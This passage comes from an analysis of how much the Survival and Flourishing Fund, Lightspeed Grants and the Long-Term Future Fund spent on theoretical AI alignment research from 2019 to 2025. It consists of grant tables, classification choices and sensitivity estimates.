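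The largest grant connected to the theory groups is $3,247,000 for ARC, in the first round of 2023. Although ARC was a mixed group that year, the grant counts towards neither total because the list names ARC's evaluations team as the recipient. It is larger than the core total for all seven years. The only other relevant grant in the round is $69,000 for Topos.

Several new groups received grants in the second round of 2023. Timaeus received $455,000 and PIBBSS $186,000. Orthogonal, which tries to mathematically define a goal that would be safe to give to a very capable AI, received $55,000, the year's only core grant. The totals use these amounts as listed, although some of the money seems to have come through Lightspeed Grants.

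In 2024 the fund recommended $197,000 for ARC, which was by then a theory organisation again, and $103,000 for Eisenstat. MIRI's $54,000 is a borderline case because its theorists left mid-year. The money probably paid for work after their departure, so neither total includes it. A separate round that year was for hardware for controlling AI chips and included no theory.

In 2025 core theory received $1,667,000, more than five times the previous year's figure but still less than 5 per cent of the round. Apart from the laboratory CORAL, the recipients were individual researchers and a small new organisation, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which is listed once for algorithm design and once for technical research. Eisenstat's programme received the most, $593,000.

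The Survival and Flourishing Fund also published how much each panel contributed in 2025. Of the core money, the six Main Track Recommenders contributed $634,000, the three Freedom Track Recommenders $691,000, the simulated average evaluator $342,000 and the Fairness Track nothing. Support for mixed theory was much more concentrated, with the Freedom Track contributing $2,238,000 of the $2,511,000, or 89 per cent. That panel consisted of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the technologist Nell Watson and one anonymous member. If Tallinn had chosen three other people, the broad total for 2025 might have been quite different.

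The first table gives the core grants in thousands of dollars, by year of the round. The years 2019 and 2021 have none.

| Core recipient | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 883 | – | – | – | – | 883 |
| Eisenstat | – | – | – | 103 | 593 | 696 |
| John Wentworth | – | – | – | – | 258 | 258 |
| AFFINE | – | – | – | – | 244 | 244 |
| David Lorell | – | – | – | – | 230 | 230 |
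| James Payor | – | – | – | – | 202 | 202 |
| ARC | – | – | – | 197 | – | 197 |
| Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs | – | 170 | – | – | – | 170 |
| CORAL | – | – | – | – | 140 | 140 |
| Orthogonal | – | – | 55 | – | – | 55 |
| **Total** | **883** | **170** | **55** | **300** | **1,667** | **3,075** |

The mixed grants follow, again in thousands of dollars. The 2025 pledges have their own column.

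| Mixed recipient | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 grants | 2025 pledges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topos Institute | – | 295 | 450 | 1,050 | 73 | 613 | 200 | 20 | 2,701 |
| ARC | – | – | – | 2,179 | – | – | – | – | 2,179 |
| ACS | – | – | – | 425 | 58 | 64 | 400 | 306 | 1,253 |
| PIBBSS | – | – | – | – | 186 | – | 20 | 994 | 1,200 |
| Timaeus | – | – | – | – | 455 | 343 | 70 | 206 | 1,074 |
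| ALTER | – | – | – | 400 | 23 | – | 60 | 22 | 505 |
| Median Group | 50 | 98 | – | 250 | – | – | – | – | 398 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | – | – | – | – | – | 260 | 85 | – | 345 |
| AGI Inherent Non-Safety | – | – | – | – | – | 135 | – | – | 135 |
| Live Theory | – | – | – | – | – | – | 58 | 70 | 128 |
| Simplex | – | – | – | – | – | 74 | – | – | 74 |
| SLT Summit organisers | – | – | – | – | 20 | – | – | – | 20 |
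| **Total** | **50** | **393** | **450** | **4,304** | **815** | **1,489** | **893** | **1,618** | **10,012** |

The list continues into 2026, when Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor, but those rows fall outside the period.

For *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund used the Recommenders' curves to rerun the 2025 simulation with larger budgets. With a further $15 million, Timaeus would have received another $450,000, and Topos and ALTER another $260,000 each. The charity that receives Payor's money would have received $40,000. Other core researchers are hard to trace in the results because they share a fiscal sponsor with unrelated projects, and the fund left out small additions. Still, the Recommenders plausibly thought individual theorists already had most of the money they could use, while groups with staff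 to hire could use more.

### What "general support" hides

Forty-five of the 48 theory rows list some form of "general support" as the purpose. The exceptions are the two conditional grants to Topos in 2020 and the grant for CatColab. The label matters a great deal for Topos, the largest recipient in the broad total, because general support can also pay for work outside alignment. It matters little for a single theorist, since a grant to support research led by Wentworth pays for Wentworth's research. If a quarter of Topos's work concerned alignment, its grants alone would make the broad total overstate the money for alignment theory by about $2 million.

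The "general support" label can also apply to a unit inside a larger organisation, in which case the words after "general support of" identify the unit. Without them, ARC's 2023 evaluations grant would look like money for a theory group. The charity column can mislead in the same way. In 2025 half of Eisenstat's grant went through MIRI and half through Ashgro, so about $296,500 of core money passed through MIRI in a year when MIRI itself counts as neither core nor mixed.

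Organisation names are also weak evidence. A search of them for "theory" would return four rows from 2019 to 2025, worth $1,242,000 in total. Two are for the training programme formerly known as SERI MATS, and one, for $480,000, is for a philosophy group at the Australian National University that studies the ethics of AI more generally. Only the fourth, $128,000 for Live Theory, counts, and it is classed as mixed.

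Live Theory is one of four recipients classed as mixed based on little more than their names. The others are the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, AGI Inherent Non-Safety, and the organisers of a summit on singular learning theory, the mathematics behind Timaeus's work. Together they account for $628,000. There is similarly little to go on for the impossibility-proofs grant, but it counts as core because its title names a method.

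The totals may also leave out some theoretical work. Modeling Cooperation received $356,000 over five rounds, $26,000 of it as a pledge. Its name could equally describe a group that studies cooperation between idealised agents, which is core theory, or one that studies competition between the companies and countries building AI, which is strategy. The list doesn't include enough information to tell which, so both totals exclude these grants.

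### What moves the totals

A few decisions affect the result much more than all the small grants combined. Each row in the table below changes one decision and keeps the others fixed.

| Decision | Core total | Broad total |
|---|---|---|
| As classified | $3.08M | $13.09M |
| ARC's 2022 grant counts as core | $5.25M | $13.09M |
| ARC's 2022 grant counts as neither | $3.08M | $10.91M |
| MIRI's 2020 grants count as mixed | $2.19M | $13.09M |
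| MIRI's 2025 pledge counts as mixed | $3.08M | $14.69M |
| Matching pledges count as zero | $3.08M | $11.47M |
| The five recipients judged mainly by name count as neither | $2.91M | $12.29M |
| The Center on Long-Term Risk, Critch and the Center for Human-Compatible AI count as mixed | $3.08M | $18.81M |

ARC's 2022 grant is a sixth of the broad total, and moving it to core would raise the core total by 71 per cent. Counting either all or none of the grant as core is not very realistic. Counting only theory's share, by headcount, would put the core total at about $3.7–3.8 million. The range of $3.1 million to $13.1 million already allows for this, but the low end is probably too low for 2022.

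Leaving out MIRI's $1,607,000 from 2025 is easier to defend, because the theorists had left a year earlier. The money is also uncertain. The fund's announcement divides it into a matching pledge of $1,392,000 and a speculation grant of $215,000, while the cumulative list marks the whole sum as a pledge, probably because the speculation grant also had matching conditions.

The exclusions in the last row, which total $5.7 million, are the most debatable. The table lists them in thousands of dollars.

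| Excluded recipient | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | – | 1,218 | – | 1,327 | 200 | 2,745 |
| BERI-CHAI Collaboration | – | 498 | 168 | 631 | – | 1,297 |
| Andrew Critch at CHAI | – | 898 | – | – | – | 898 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | 779 | – | – | – | – | 779 |
| **Total** | **779** | **2,614** | **168** | **1,958** | **200** | **5,719** |

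The Center on Long-Term Risk works to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, for instance through conflict between AI systems. Some of its research is game theory that counts as core. It also works on strategy, runs experiments and supports other people in its field, and the list doesn't show how much of its work each accounts for. CHAI, at the University of California, Berkeley, mainly does machine-learning research, with some theory about how a machine could learn what people want. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's collaboration with CHAI supplies the centre with staff and services, so its rows are the easiest of the four to leave out.

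Critch's grant is the hardest to leave out. His theorem on cooperating programs is core theory, and the grant supported him by name. But his writing at the time also covered the wider risks from AI and how to set research priorities, so his work is better described as mixed than core. The grant is excluded because he worked at CHAI, whose other grants are also excluded. Readers who would include it can add $898,000 to the broad total, or to the core total if they give more weight to the theorems.

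These exclusions explain most of the gap in 2021. Including all four recipients would raise the broad figure for that year from $450,000 to about $3.1 million and reduce the apparent jump in 2022 to an increase of about 50%.

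## The Lightspeed Grants round of 2023

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's cumulative list has only one core theory grant for 2023, $55,000 for Orthogonal. Lightspeed Grants ran a round in the same half of the year and recommended between $0.86 million and $1.75 million for core theory. The range is wide because the public record describes eight of the grants in only two or three words each. The $55,000 was Lightspeed money, so adding the two funders' figures counts it twice.

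### From $5 million to $9.62 million

Lightcone Infrastructure opened the round in June 2023 and took applications until 6 July. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone and had made grants for the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, thought that existing funders asked for needlessly complicated applications and took months to answer. Lightspeed's form was supposed to take one or two hours, and applicants could ask for $5,000 to $5 million. Those who needed money quickly could also seek a "venture grant" from the people who approve the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants.

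Unlike the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed Grants let individuals apply without first finding a fiscal sponsor. This probably helped theorists, who often work alone. Most of Lightspeed's grants went to individuals or small projects.

The roughly 600 requests came to about $150 million. Habryka thought $15 million to $20 million of this met the standard he had applied at the other two funds. The announced budget was $5 million, but Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million in 95 grants. About one request in six succeeded, but the grants covered only about 6 per cent of the money requested.

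Lightcone paid five evaluators $20,000 each. Like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Recommenders, they drew marginal utility curves for the applicants, but Lightspeed divided the money differently. Each evaluator first allocated their budget as if nobody else were giving. When two evaluators had funded the same dollar of a grant, each got half of it back and allocated the refund to whatever they would fund next. This step repeated, with smaller refunds each time, until the refunds were close to zero.

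In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, with $100,000 each, this method would give the mathematicians at Lemma about $57,000, compared with $66,667 under the simplified S-Process. Ana has to pay half of every Probe dollar that she and Ben both want, so she has less left for Lemma. A theory group with a single enthusiastic evaluator therefore gets slightly less money than under turn-taking.

The first of two tranches of grants totaled $5.67 million, close to the announced budget, and the second totaled $3.95 million. Twenty-seven of the 95 recipients were funded only in the second. This fits Habryka's later account that the round received extra money and reversed some of its rejections.

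### A list without descriptions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published Lightspeed's grants, at Tallinn's request, when it announced its own round in the second half of the year. The 95 amounts add up to $9,623,415, which matches the published total of $9.62 million, so the list is probably complete.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table of the grants contains very little about what the money was for. For 68 of the grants, worth $4.68 million, it lists both the receiving charity and the purpose as "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement". Lightcone did not publish its own table. Habryka later said that it should have, but that the job had seemed less important once the Fund had published the grants. He also mentioned a possible retrospective, but no fuller announcement seems to have followed.

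Each of these 68 grants therefore has only a short label, usually a surname and a topic, such as "Jha Agent Foundations Research". The recipients' own accounts of their work have not been checked, so the classification below rests mainly on the labels.

| Grant | Recommended | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $493,000 | Core |
| Payor Alignment Research | $266,000 | Core |
| Jha Agent Foundations Research | $100,400 | Core |
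| ALTER | $339,900 | Mixed |
| ACS | $231,500 | Mixed |
| Carroll Developmental Interpretability | $50,900 | Mixed |
| Timaeus | $29,400 | Mixed |
| Agency Foundations Hackathon | $9,000 | Mixed |
| Hebbar Cognition Theory | $269,200 | Unclear |
| Wang AI Safety Research | $244,500 | Unclear |
| Carey AI Safety Research | $191,000 | Unclear |
| Thibodeau Alignment Research | $88,000 | Unclear |
| Bhatt AI Safety Research | $40,000 | Unclear |
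| Fox Agency Research | $32,500 | Unclear |
| Pope Alignment Research | $10,800 | Unclear |
| Krachun AI Safety Research | $9,900 | Unclear |

The grant to Orthogonal, already classed as core in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, is the one that most clearly belongs in the core class, and it accounts for 57 per cent of the money there. Jha's grant is labelled with the name of MIRI's old field, so it is core unless the label is misleading.

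The label on Payor's grant would fit almost any alignment research. The grant counts as core because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 entry for him describes the work as "Formal Verification Foundations Research", though this is evidence about his later work rather than his work in 2023. Without his grant, the core total would be $593,400.

The grants classed as mixed follow earlier decisions. ALTER, ACS and Timaeus are classed as they were in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list. Carroll's grant is for developmental interpretability, which Timaeus also works on, so it is mixed too. The hackathon is mixed because, like the retreat for the winners of ARC's contest, it is an event on a theoretical subject.

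Some grants with "theory" in their labels still count as neither. "Shard Theory Model Internals", at $116,500, is about the internals of trained models, judging by its label. The SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program and its London branch are general training programmes. The count also excludes the $197,659 that Lightspeed recommended for the Long-Term Future Fund, because that fund passes its money on to other grantees.

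### How much the unclear labels matter

The eight unclear grants total $885,900, slightly more than the three core grants together. Their labels include terms like alignment, AI safety, agency or cognition, but no method. "Cognition theory" could be a mathematical account of how any mind works, or a theory of what happens inside a trained network. "Agency research" is just as ambiguous. A person doing "AI safety research" could be proving theorems, running experiments or studying policy.

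| | Unclear grants count as neither | Unclear grants count as core |
|---|---|---|
| Core total | $859,400 | $1,745,300 |
| Broad total | $1,520,100 | $2,406,000 |

The low figures are probably more accurate. Seven of the grants to individuals have "interpretability" in their labels, while only Jha's label includes an established field of theory. If the people whose grants had vaguer labels were doing a similar mixture of work, most of them were not theorists. Hebbar's grant is the most likely exception, and adding it alone would raise the core total to about $1.13 million.

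Going by the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list alone, core theory received less money in 2023 than in any other year except 2019 and 2021. Adding even the low figure for Lightspeed brings the 2023 total to about the same as in 2020, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $883,000 for MIRI. Almost 9 per cent of Lightspeed's money went to core theory, compared with less than 5 per cent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's much larger 2025 round.

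### Where the two lists overlap

Tallinn was the largest funder of both the Lightspeed round and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, and many applicants applied to both, but the evaluators were different. Lightspeed settled its amounts first, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund took them into account to avoid accidentally overfunding anyone. The Fund recommended nothing for Orthogonal or ALTER, but its Recommenders may have thought that Lightspeed had already given both organizations enough.

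The Survival and Flourishing Fund's cumulative list includes part of the Lightspeed money without labelling it as Lightspeed's. The table compares the figures in the two lists for five organisations.

| Organisation | Lightspeed, first tranche | Lightspeed, second tranche | The fund's own round | Cumulative list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $438,000 | $55,000 | $0 | $55,000 |
| ALTER | $316,900 | $23,000 | $0 | $23,000 |
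| MATS London | $185,300 | $97,000 | $0 | $97,000 |
| ACS | $185,500 | $46,000 | $12,000 | $58,000 |
| Timaeus | $0 | $29,400 | $426,000 | $455,000 |

In each case, the cumulative list gives the second tranche plus the recommendation from the fund's own round, rounded to the nearest thousand, and omits the first tranche. This is clearest for Orthogonal, ALTER and MATS London, for which the fund's own round added nothing.

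The same pattern holds for all 23 organisations with a second tranche, except that a few amounts were rounded down instead of up. The Campaign for Responsible AI, EffiSciences and Global Shield received only a first tranche, and the cumulative list has no rows for them in this round.

The cumulative list does not include grants to individuals or their second tranches. Payor's second tranche was $56,000 and Jha's was $15,000, but neither person has a row for 2023, so their grants need no correction.

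Adding the two funders' theory totals double-counts $55,000 in the core figure, all of it for Orthogonal. It double-counts $153,400 in the broad figure, which also includes $23,000 for ALTER, $46,000 for ACS and $29,400 for Timaeus. Across all causes, about $2 million of Lightspeed's grants also appear on the cumulative list.

| | Core, low | Core, high | Broad, low | Broad, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
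| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2019–2025 | $3,075,000 | $3,075,000 | $13,087,000 | $13,087,000 |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | $859,400 | $1,745,300 | $1,520,100 | $2,406,000 |
| Overlap | −$55,000 | −$55,000 | −$153,400 | −$153,400 |
| **Both funders** | **$3,879,400** | **$4,765,300** | **$14,453,700** | **$15,339,600** |

### What Orthogonal was due to receive

The records give three different amounts for Orthogonal: $55,000 in the cumulative list, $493,000 in Lightspeed's recommendation, and $713,000 that the group was due to receive.

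The difference comes from a $275,000 speculation grant, and Orthogonal kept all of it. The grant replaced Lightspeed's second tranche of $55,000 and the $0 from the fund's own round because it was larger than the two combined. The first tranche of $438,000 was still due in full, bringing the total to $713,000.

The two lists add up to $548,000, but that total counts the second tranche twice. Adding the speculation grant brings it to $823,000, which also counts money that the speculation grant had replaced.

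The Survival and Flourishing Fund's totals support the figure of $713,000. The fund expected to distribute $2.51 million more than the two rounds had recommended, because eight recipients had already been given larger amounts. Orthogonal's excess was $220,000, the difference between its speculation grant and the $55,000 it replaced. The largest excess was $777,000, for a research group at MIT to which Tallinn had given $1 million directly. The eight excesses add up to $2,510,827, which is consistent with this reading of Orthogonal's grant.

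The totals above use recommended amounts, as they do for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's other rounds. Counting the money that recipients were due to receive would add $220,000 to core theory for Orthogonal and $66,000 to mixed theory for the Topos Institute. Topos had a speculation grant of $70,000 and a recommendation of $4,000. The low estimate for the two funders together would then be about $4.1 million for core theory and $14.7 million for the broad total, before similar additions for Payor and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute in 2025.

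## The Long-Term Future Fund's reports and database

The Long-Term Future Fund paid theorists directly, usually with a stipend for a few months or a year. It spent roughly $1.9 million on core theory from 2019 to 2025, or $4.2 million with mixed theory counted in full. Individually identifiable grants make up $1.27 million of the core total and $2.68 million of the broad total. The rest is an estimate for periods not covered by the payout reports used here.

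### How the fund worked and why it closed

Most of the fund's managers spent less than half their time on it and the rest running organisations or doing research. According to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund deliberately relied on people who did the kind of work it funded. In spring 2021 it had three regular managers, Asya Bergal, Adam Gleave and Oliver Habryka, and had begun inviting guest managers for short periods.

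The fund made grants in rounds until mid-2021, when it began taking applications at any time. EA Funds told applicants they could ask for $1,000 to $500,000, and sometimes more. Applications rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Bergal gives a median response time of 29 days for this period.

One manager investigated each application and adjusted the budget. For new grantees, the managers often aimed to pay about 70 per cent of what the person would earn in industry, so someone who could earn $150,000 would get around $105,000 for a year. Disputed applications went to a vote. In their report covering May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues explain that the fund leaned towards a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. Like the S-Process, this rule helped applicants with a single strong supporter.

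Money became scarcer at the end of 2022, and the managers raised their standard for grants. Bergal estimated that 28 per cent of the grants from earlier that year would not have met the new standard. The managers raised it several more times until about September 2023, then lowered it as donations recovered. The acceptance rate, counting applications that the managers rejected at first sight, was 37 per cent from January 2022 to April 2023 and 19 per cent over the following 11 months.

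By 2025 the fund had gone back to dated rounds. A commenter on the announcement of its first 2025 round (Long-Term Future Fund, 2024) quoted the application page, which ruled out grants ending after 31 August 2025, so a theorist could not have received a full year's stipend from that round.

In 2026 the managers stepped back and EA Funds closed the fund. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, has a different team under Lowe Lundin and makes grants to early-stage projects that reduce risks from powerful AI. The departing managers thought the old name would give the new team a reputation it had not earned. They planned to spend roughly $2.8 million of the remaining money on existing applications and other long-term projects, and to give the other $0.9 million to the new fund.

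The managers left partly because they thought their own projects were a better use of their time and other funders now ran large programmes for small AI safety grants. The closing announcement also describes legal friction, with grants to individuals among those that took a disproportionate amount of work. This matters for theory because every core grant identified below went to an individual. Grants to individuals remain within the new fund's scope.

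### Written reasons and one-line purposes

The fund's payout reports contain write-ups, in which a manager explains why a grant seemed worth making, and lists, which give each grant's amount and a line or two on its purpose. In the 2021 reports, write-ups were the norm. Bergal's 2023 report has 15 write-ups and a table of about 260 grants. Zhang and colleagues give seven highlighted write-ups, none about theory.

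EA Funds also publishes the *Grants Database*, a downloadable list of 1,591 grants made by its four funds between 2017 and 2025. Like the tables, it gives each grant's purpose in one line but not the reasons for the grant.

Zhang and colleagues explain that grantees usually wrote these lines themselves when they applied, and that managers occasionally adjusted them. A line therefore describes what the applicant planned to do. The plan may have changed, and applicants had some incentive to use words that the managers would like.

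The amounts are also inexact, since the write-ups and tables sometimes give different figures. Bergal's write-up of the retreat for winners of ARC's contest gives $54,543, while the table gives $72,000. For a project on the regulation of prediction markets, the figures are $71,000 and $138,000, respectively. The totals here use the tables because they cover far more grants than the write-ups.

The tables are also incomplete. The entries in Bergal's table add up to about $10.0 million, and grantees who asked for no public report received another $1.41 million. That leaves about $1.6 million of the $13.0 million that the managers recommended unaccounted for. Some of this was probably never paid, since the fund had paid out only $12.16 million. At least one 2022 grant is missing from the table, a $31,500 supplement for the researcher Alexander Turner that Habryka mentions in a write-up.

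### Judging a grant from one line

A grant's one-line purpose can omit the detail needed to classify it. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) gives the purpose of Adam Shimi's $60,000 grant of 2021 as "Independent research in AI alignment for a year", to help him move from theoretical computer science to AI research. This mentions theory only in naming the field he was leaving. According to Gleave's write-up, Shimi planned to work on a formal definition of goal-directedness, the property of behaving as if pursuing a goal, so the grant is core theory.

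Some grants can be classified from their descriptions alone. Johannes C. Mayer received $24,000 to "Turn intuitions, like goals, wanting, abilities, into concepts applicable to computational systems", and Tamsin Leake received $30,000 for "formal alignment and agent foundations". Both grants are for core theory, even if the work produced no results.

Words such as "theoretical" and "prove" are less reliable signs of theoretical work. Nicky Pochinkov's $50,000 grant in 2022 was for "theoretical AI alignment research", but its stated aim was to understand how machine-learning models work, so it counts as mixed. Thomas Kwa received $75,000 in December 2023, partly to prove how accurate one small attention-based network is. That proof concerned the behaviour of a particular model and the rest of the project was experimental, so the grant counts as neither theoretical nor mixed.

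Grants to the same researchers can fall into different categories. Lucius Bushnaq and two others received $125,000 in 2022 to investigate why neural networks develop modules, parts that work fairly independently of one another. It is unclear from the stated purpose whether they would use mathematics or experiments, so the grant counts as mixed. In 2023 Bushnaq and a colleague received three payments to "find formalisms for modularity in neural networks", and these count as core. ARC's attempts to define an explanation of a network's behaviour also count as core.

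John Wentworth received the most core funding, but one of his grants is classified as mixed. He received $35,000 in 2021 for tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the fund managers described as an empirical claim. Readers who prefer to classify grants by person rather than by project can move the $35,000 from mixed to core.

Training in a theoretical subject also counts as mixed. The $316,000 for SERI MATS still counts as neither, but the decision is closer because Bergal's table lists the programme's aim as increasing "the number of alignment theorists". The mentors at the time included Wentworth and Evan Hubinger, but also Beth Barnes, who was testing language models.

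Sixteen entries, totaling about $797,000, are too vague to classify. The largest are $96,000 for Garrett Baker's "alignment research", $82,298 for Samuel Brown's work on preventing AI from locking in particular values, and two grants of $80,000 each. The main figures put all sixteen in neither category, as with Lightspeed's unclear labels.

### Why the managers paid for theory

The write-ups show managers funding theoretical work they could not fully assess. In 2023 the fund gave $100,000 to Vanessa Kosoy. Habryka had engaged little with her learning-theoretic research, which he found technically dense, and had met nobody who could explain it to him simply. He relied on good references and her contributions to other discussions, and guessed that the research would expose mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works.

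The grant covered half her stipend for two years, and MIRI paid the other half. Under the convention on years, the whole $100,000 counts in 2023.

Habryka called the fund's grants to Turner probably among its best in recent years, even though he thought Turner's research was heading in the wrong direction. Turner had proved theorems about when AI systems would seek power, and was now working on shard theory, an account of how rewards in training shape a system's values. Neither excited Habryka, but Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected from such an approach, and Habryka thought it important to reward work that showed him to be at least partly wrong. He did regret the formal presentation of the power-seeking theorems, which had led people to overestimate what they proved.

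Gleave gave a more conventional case for Shimi. Gleave thought imprecise language caused a lot of confusion in AI safety. He doubted that anyone would find a definition of goal-directedness that everyone accepted, but expected the attempt to reveal hidden assumptions. He was wary of year-long independent projects, because few people are productive alone, but was reassured that Shimi had a doctorate and about an hour a week with Hubinger. On the other hand, Shimi's papers on distributed computing had only six citations.

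Gleave also supported Joe Collman, who received $35,000 in July 2021 to study amplification, a family of proposals for using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. According to Bergal and colleagues, Collman had found a new problem in AI safety via debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge, and had proposed a fix that keeps part of the debater ignorant of some information. Gleave thought this promising but had seen no detailed write-up. He noted that Collman had published little after several years of funding, and said he would give more weight to concrete output if Collman applied again.

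Four of the six fund managers gave Wentworth's 2021 application the maximum score, one gave it a lower score, and one did not score it.

The earliest grants relied even more on personal impressions. In its first round of 2019, the fund supported three independent researchers, Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo, for what it called deconfusion research. The manager who recommended them had learned a lot from talking with each of them, and expected MIRI researchers to judge the quality of their results.

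Matthew Gray, a guest manager, supported a new interpretability company partly because others can readily verify and replicate such experimental research. Theory is harder to check, so the managers relied on references and conversation. For this reason, theorists probably benefited from the fund's willingness to make a grant on the strength of one manager's enthusiasm. That willingness also means that a change of managers could have substantially changed the total spent on theory.

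By 2024 the managers had raised their standard for funding mechanistic interpretability, partly to encourage work on other agendas. They thought other funders now supported interpretability well. Theorists do not seem to have gained much from the change in its early months. The only core grant from January to April 2024 was Wentworth's $200,000.

### The theory grants

Twenty-five core grants can be identified by name. The amounts listed are those recommended. For Kosoy's 2020 grant, the fund says only that the amount was similar to her later $100,000 grant.

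| Year | Recipient | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Vanessa Kosoy | about $100,000 | Learning-theoretic alignment |
| 2020 | Alexander Turner | $30,000 | When AI designs seek power |
| 2021 | Adam Shimi | $60,000 | Goal-directedness |
| 2021 | Joe Collman | $35,000 | Amplification and debate |
| 2021 | Alexander Turner | $30,000 | Formalising the avoidance of side effects |
| 2022 | John Wentworth | $180,000 | Natural abstraction |
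| 2022 | Daniel Herrmann | $64,000 | Embedded agency: agents that are part of the world they act on |
| 2022 | Magdalena Wache | $62,040 | Trial of theoretical research |
| 2022 | Jack Ryan | $25,000 | Evaluation of alignment theory agendas |
| 2022 | Matthias Georg Mayer | $24,000 | Finding meaningful concepts in computational systems |
| 2022 | Johannes C. Mayer | $24,000 | Goals and abilities as formal concepts |
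| 2022 | Steve Petersen | $20,815 | Foundations of agency |
| 2023 | Lucius Bushnaq and Avery Griffin, three entries | $136,562 | Formalisms for modularity |
| 2023 | Vanessa Kosoy | $100,000 | Learning-theoretic alignment |
| 2023 | Cole Wyeth | $50,000 | Extending AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent |
| 2023 | Tamsin Leake | $30,000 | Formal alignment, agent foundations |
| 2023 | Andrey Tumas | $30,000 | Theory of interpretable world models |
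| 2023 | Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas, two entries | $29,760 | What goes wrong when a system over-optimises an imperfect measure |
| 2023 | Matt MacDermott | $24,000 | Agent foundations |
| 2023 | Alfred Harwood | $11,000 | Decision theory |
| 2023 | Alex Altair | $8,000 | A framework for optimisation |
| 2024 | John Wentworth | $200,000 | Natural abstraction |

Wentworth received $380,000, about 30 per cent of the money in the table. He is the only one of these recipients who also has a core grant in his own name on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, so the Long-Term Future Fund was mostly paying people who are not on that list.

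The mixed grants total $1.41 million. PIBBSS received $384,000 of this in three grants, and Turner received $220,000 in 2023 for a year of work on both shard theory and interpretability. The other large grants were $125,000 for Bushnaq's first project, $100,000 each for Timaeus and for David Udell's work on shard theory, and $72,000 for the contest retreat. Most of the rest were small, and the smallest was $2,500 for a computer.

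### Filling in the missing periods

The payout reports used for this count cover November 2020 to July 2021 and January 2022 to April 2024. They describe about $17.5 million of grants, of which 6.5 per cent went to core theory and 8.0 per cent to mixed theory. Applying these shares to the fund's spending outside those dates gives an estimate of its remaining theory grants.

| Missing period | Fund's grants | How the figure was obtained |
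|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.4M | Assumed equal to 2020; the first round alone was $923,150 |
| 2020 | $1.4M | The fund's own total for the year |
| August–December 2021 | $2.0M | Number of applications, as explained below |
| May–December 2024 | $3.2M | McAleese's $5.4M for the year, less $2.2M listed for January to April |
| 2025 | $3.0M | The guess in the 2026 digest of funders |

The number of applications gives a rough estimate of spending in late 2021. From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund received about 1,188 applications (69 a month for 12 months, then 90 a month for four) and recommended $13.0 million, or $10,900 per application. At that rate, 175 applications over five months (35 a month) imply about $1.9 million. The figure in the table adds $83,600 for two July grants that this count leaves unclassified.

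For core theory in 2020, the scaled figure would be $91,000, but Kosoy's and Turner's grants add up to $130,000, so the total uses that amount instead. The next table shows the result in thousands of dollars.

| Year | Core, identified | Core, scaled | Mixed, identified | Mixed, scaled | Broad total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | 91 | – | 112 | 203 |
| 2020 | 130 | – | – | 112 | 242 |
| 2021 | 125 | 130 | 38 | 160 | 453 |
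| 2022 | 400 | – | 619 | – | 1,019 |
| 2023 | 419 | – | 493 | – | 912 |
| 2024 | 200 | 208 | 258 | 256 | 922 |
| 2025 | – | 195 | – | 240 | 435 |
| **Total** | **1,274** | **624** | **1,408** | **880** | **4,186** |

The scaled part of the estimate depends on the share of money assumed to go to core theory. That share was about 5 per cent in the 2021 reports and about 9 per cent in the first four months of 2024, when Wentworth's was the only core theory grant. Using 5 per cent throughout would give a core total of about $1.75 million, and using 9 per cent would give about $2.1 million.

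The figure for 2019 is probably too low. Besides the three deconfusion grants, that year's first round supported Turner's doctoral research on agents that pursue their goals only mildly and accept correction. The figure for 2025 is the least reliable, since the total is a guess and the limit on end dates may have deterred theorists who wanted a longer stipend.

### Withheld and anonymous grants

Public reports became optional for the fund's grantees in 2021. From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund recommended $13.0 million in grants, including $1.41 million to 52 grantees who asked not to have a public report. From May 2023 to March 2024, it recommended $6.29 million, including $529,819 to another 13 who asked the same. The totals above exclude these grants, which come to $1.94 million.

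If the withheld grants had the same share of theory as the rest, they would add about $126,000 to the core total and $281,000 to the broad total. If their share were twice as high, they would add about $252,000 and $562,000.

Anonymous grants offer some evidence about which assumption is best, because their purposes are public. Bergal's table lists about 70 of them, worth roughly $2.1 million. Only one has a stated purpose that mentions theory, a $14,019 stipend for research and articles on language models, agent foundations and alignment. Zhang and colleagues count 25 anonymous grantees, with a total of $790,251. The individual grants they list for these grantees add up to about $1.0 million, and the lower figure may reflect what the fund actually paid.

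Only one of the 25 grants is partly theoretical. It paid two researchers $53,400 to write a formal definition of human disempowerment and then use it to train and evaluate models, so it counts as mixed.

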